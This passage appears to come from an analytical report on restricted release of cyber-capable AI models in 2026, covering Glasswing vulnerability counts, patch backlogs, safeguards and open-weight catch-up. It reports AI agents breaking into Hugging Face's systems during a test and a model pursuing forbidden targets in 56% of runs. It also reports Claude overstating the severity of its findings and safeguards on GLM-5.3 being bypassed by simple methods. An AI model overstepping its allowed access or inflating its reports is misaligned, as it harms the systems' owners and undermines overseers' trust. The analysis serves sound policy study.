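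Scorers would then need to estimate how much misuse they had missed. If a developer finds 40 cases, a government agency finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists, the developer has found a third of the agency's cases. This suggests that it found about a third of all cases, or 40 out of about 120, although the two lists contain only 60 different cases. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. Developers and agencies share information, which increases the overlap, so the true total would probably be higher.

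They would also have to agree on what counts as harm and on what would have happened without the model. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents separates plausible dangers from harm that has already occurred, and its automated system classed Astra's release as a plausible danger. That distinction keeps a frightening test result from being counted as an attack, but it doesn't show how much the model added, since some criminals would have broken into the same organisations anyway. To measure that, researchers would need to compare attackers who used the model with similar attackers who didn't.

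Even a perfect scoring system couldn't settle predictions about very rare catastrophes. If the chance of an event is 2% a year, observers would have to wait almost 150 years for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can make more useful predictions about the steps that would precede a catastrophe, such as how often experts will get past the safeguards in the next six months.

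## What restricted release has achieved and what it has cost

Restricting a model could be worthwhile even if developers forecast misuse poorly, as long as defenders make progress in the meantime. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its Project Glasswing partners on April 7, 2026. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that came close to Mythos Preview on some tests of attack skills. Defenders therefore had a head start of roughly five months, which they used very unevenly.

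### What defenders found and repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that, six weeks into the programme, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many large websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

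These figures come from the partners through Anthropic, and most count flaws found rather than flaws fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own software, so outsiders can't measure that part of the programme. Mozilla is an exception because it published the 271 Firefox flaws it had found and fixed while testing the model.

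Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow. It keeps a public dashboard, and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
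| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The stages don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Thousands of confirmed findings had not been reported. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to review and report them, though some were flaws that others had already reported.

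Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count of fixes by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The total, 5,083, is almost the same as Anthropic's total for reports, so the two counts differ only on fixes. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's count of 629 fixes includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger.

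How quickly maintainers appear to be fixing flaws depends on the measure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 additional fixes between September 8 and November 2, and calls the overall result "a staggering failure". But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had recorded 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in early September. By that measure, maintainers patched another 208 in the same two months, so repairs had not stalled. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, picked the less favourable number.

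Anthropic's own figures support the wider complaint. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By November they had fixed 629 of 5,087. The share fixed doubled to about 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the autumn rate of roughly 115 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is smaller, since some of the unchecked reports are wrong and maintainers will decide that other flaws aren't worth fixing.

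It is hard to say how many of the findings are wrong. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but those are only 17% of the total, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had much worse results with 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by early November, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Claude also tends to overstate how serious its findings are. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

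A separate Anthropic figure suggests that people limit the speed of repair more than models do. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who must first receive and check a stranger's report. The total doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones, so it can't show that Opus 4.7 did more good than Mythos Preview. But it suggests that an organisation able to repair its own software could have improved its security a good deal without the restricted model.

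VulnCheck also looked at whether attackers had used the flaws that Anthropic found. It linked 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks on two of them. If they had been attacked at the same rate as all flaws, about 1.4%, the number would have been about six. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

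### What the restricted phase taught the developers

Neither Anthropic's May update nor its June announcement of Claude Fable 5 describes a dangerous use or a weakness in the safeguards that partners discovered and tests had missed. The one unexpected use in the update is benign. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. Partners may have made other discoveries that weren't published. But finding dangers or weaknesses that tests missed would be the best justification for a restricted phase as a way of gathering information, and the public record contains no example of it.

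Anthropic had expected to help defenders find flaws, but within weeks the hard part was checking, reporting and patching them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. As a result of this experience, Anthropic built services for maintainers, but it learned little from this about what attackers would do with the model.

The safeguards changed more than the evidence about misuse did. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5. By then it had extended its classifiers from exploits to other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines on it. It had also added a filter to detect distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

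The published reasons for these changes come from tests. For biology, Anthropic cites an exercise in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the way a harmless virus used in gene therapy assembles its outer shell. The answers were unpublished and Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for the task, but they did better than specialised protein models. The company concluded that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons might no longer be enough. It could have run the exercise without giving the model to anyone, so the restricted phase mainly gave its engineers time to build the filters.

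In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during an internal cybersecurity test before a release. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and then built a test with tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Although the incident concerned the models' own conduct rather than misuse by a customer, it shows that close monitoring of internal use can expose a failure that earlier tests missed, even without outside users.

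### How access widened

Both companies have widened access largely by vetting more people. Glasswing started with twelve large technology companies and had about 50 partners by late May. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries then joined.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose to lift safeguards one field at a time. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Separating the fields limits what a single compromised account can do, but a researcher whose work combines them would need both sets lifted.

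For everyone else, both fields stayed largely closed. Anthropic kept the boundary wider than it thought ideal because it wanted to release the model quickly and more precise filters weren't ready. It described the broad biology filter as a measure "for the time being" and promised to narrow the safeguards as they improved. Starting broad was reasonable, because an overly broad filter is easier to fix than the damage from an attack. However, Anthropic set no date or measurable target for narrowing the safeguards.

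By October, Anthropic was also running a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the cybersecurity safeguards. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged this programme with Glasswing and created three tiers of access. Anthropic was still separating public from restricted models in November, when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

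Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes another way to widen the benefits without giving people access to the model. A free scanner periodically checks a project's code with the company's strongest models. Maintainers receive the findings but can't direct the model at other people's software, which avoids much of the dual-use problem. However, they have to sort out the false alarms themselves, and curl's 19 rejected reports are an early example.

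OpenAI had started loosening its restrictions for defenders before Astra. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the company had made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. With Astra in September, OpenAI began again with a small group of testers and planned to add the vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue next.

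### What the restrictions cost legitimate users

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. When this happens, users are told and still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so most people lose little.

Nearly all of the people affected by the safeguards are probably legitimate users. Suppose 4% of sessions trigger a safeguard and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Then out of every 10,000 sessions, 400 trigger a safeguard, and at least 399 of those are legitimate. The safeguards may still be worth having if the one remaining session could have caused great harm. An average over all sessions also hides differences between users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan holidays may never notice the safeguards, while a biologist or a security tester may trigger them every day.

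OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, but did not say in its announcement how often they would interrupt work. OpenAI warned that the checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity, especially during long agent runs. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue. Through the API the task simply stops, which is a bigger problem for a company that leaves agents running overnight. Some of these interruptions come from a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself, so not all of them result from efforts to prevent misuse.

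Restricted release also disadvantages defenders whom nobody has vetted, though this is less visible. Z.ai used their situation to promote GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not just to customers approved by a few closed-model companies. The argument serves Z.ai's interests, but the gap is real. An organisation that joined Glasswing in early June had about three months with the restricted model before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and one that never joined had none.

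Volunteers face burdens too, even when they benefit. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Other people can then read about those flaws before anyone fixes them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also gives maintainers less time. From January 2027, the company will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, and it sends a suggested patch where it can.

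### Resold accounts and copied abilities

Outsiders can get around restrictions on a hosted model by using the accounts of people who are allowed to use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Anthropic both reported in autumn 2026 that criminals were reselling access to commercial models. A resold ordinary account lets the buyer hide their identity and get around bans, but the model's filters still apply. A vetted account is far more valuable, because Daybreak Blue members can use Astra to build exploits and ordinary users almost never can. By the end of August, Anthropic had still found no malicious cyber activity on its models with restricted abilities, so there is no sign that resale had opened those abilities to attackers by then.

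Distillation can also spread a restricted model's abilities, though more slowly. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models, and it worries that those models could lack safeguards. No published evidence shows that Z.ai caught up this way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. If a competitor can build the ability that way, restricting access to Mythos Preview would not have prevented it.

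Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, gave selected security partners access, and held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the registration that Anthropic and OpenAI still require for their most capable hacking models. According to Reuters, Z.ai had added request screening, monitoring and trained refusals. Screening and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model, and someone with the weights can often train the refusals away.

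Refusals were easy to get around even before that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests for Anthropic, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot, tried to limit the ability itself, which is one of the few options for a developer that intends to publish its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and that its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33%. Much of the skill needed for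 an attack is presumably ordinary coding ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. The weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so anyone with enough computing power can now try to restore the lost ability by training the model on the missing material.

### How many months the delay bought

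The simplest estimate is 4.7 months, from April 7, when partners got Mythos Preview, to about August 28, when Z.ai's two-week delay ended. It depends on GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview being comparable, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Anthropic's exploit tests support the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai's model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83.1%, but models released without restrictions score nearly as well on that benchmark. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its warnings about Mythos Preview came true, though it also had an interest in presenting its own model as far ahead.

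Broader measures put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that, on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That would put it level with models from around February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. By October those included models stronger than Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't show how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview.

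Government tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, can be used to check the usual size of the gap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated network attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

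| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI: simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI: cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Anthropic: exploits | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos Preview (April) | Just under 5 months |
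| Barry: combined index | GLM-5.3 (August) | Best closed models of about February | 6 to 7 months |

The restriction delayed unrestricted access to comparable exploit skills by an estimated five to seven months. If Epoch's gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model should have matched it between early October and early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out at the end of that period, but Moonshot's published score doesn't show whether it matched Mythos Preview. The restriction delayed access to flaw-finding skills much less, because models that were already public could find many of the same flaws with a good scaffold.

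Some attackers may have gained these abilities sooner. Fable 5 made the same class of abilities publicly available, with safeguards, nine weeks after Glasswing began, so a group able to defeat those safeguards would not have needed GLM-5.3. Z.ai's staff had their model before August, and anyone they shared it with might have too. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up for them, so the true gaps may be a little shorter than its figures.

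Later restrictions may provide a shorter delay. AISI measured gaps of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The attacks also get cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched.

A browser maker that could repair and distribute its own software had enough time to fix flaws during the five-month head start, but most open-source projects in Anthropic's search did not. By Garrity's count, fewer than one in ten findings had reached a maintainer by early September, about a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out. In the early months, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw once they started on it. So for much of the head start, flaws were still waiting to be checked or reported.

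Delay is risky because somebody else, including an attacker with another model, may find the same flaw while Anthropic is still holding it. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number of entries marked as duplicates also rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, though some of those may be flaws that Claude itself found more than once. Anthropic sees more rediscovery as models improve, and gave this as a reason for shortening its deadlines.

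By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, there was no visible sign of the feared wave of serious attacks using the model. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, found no grave attack publicly attributed to it and considers this a point against banning such models. But five or six weeks is a short time, and Z.ai can't see what people do with copies they run themselves.
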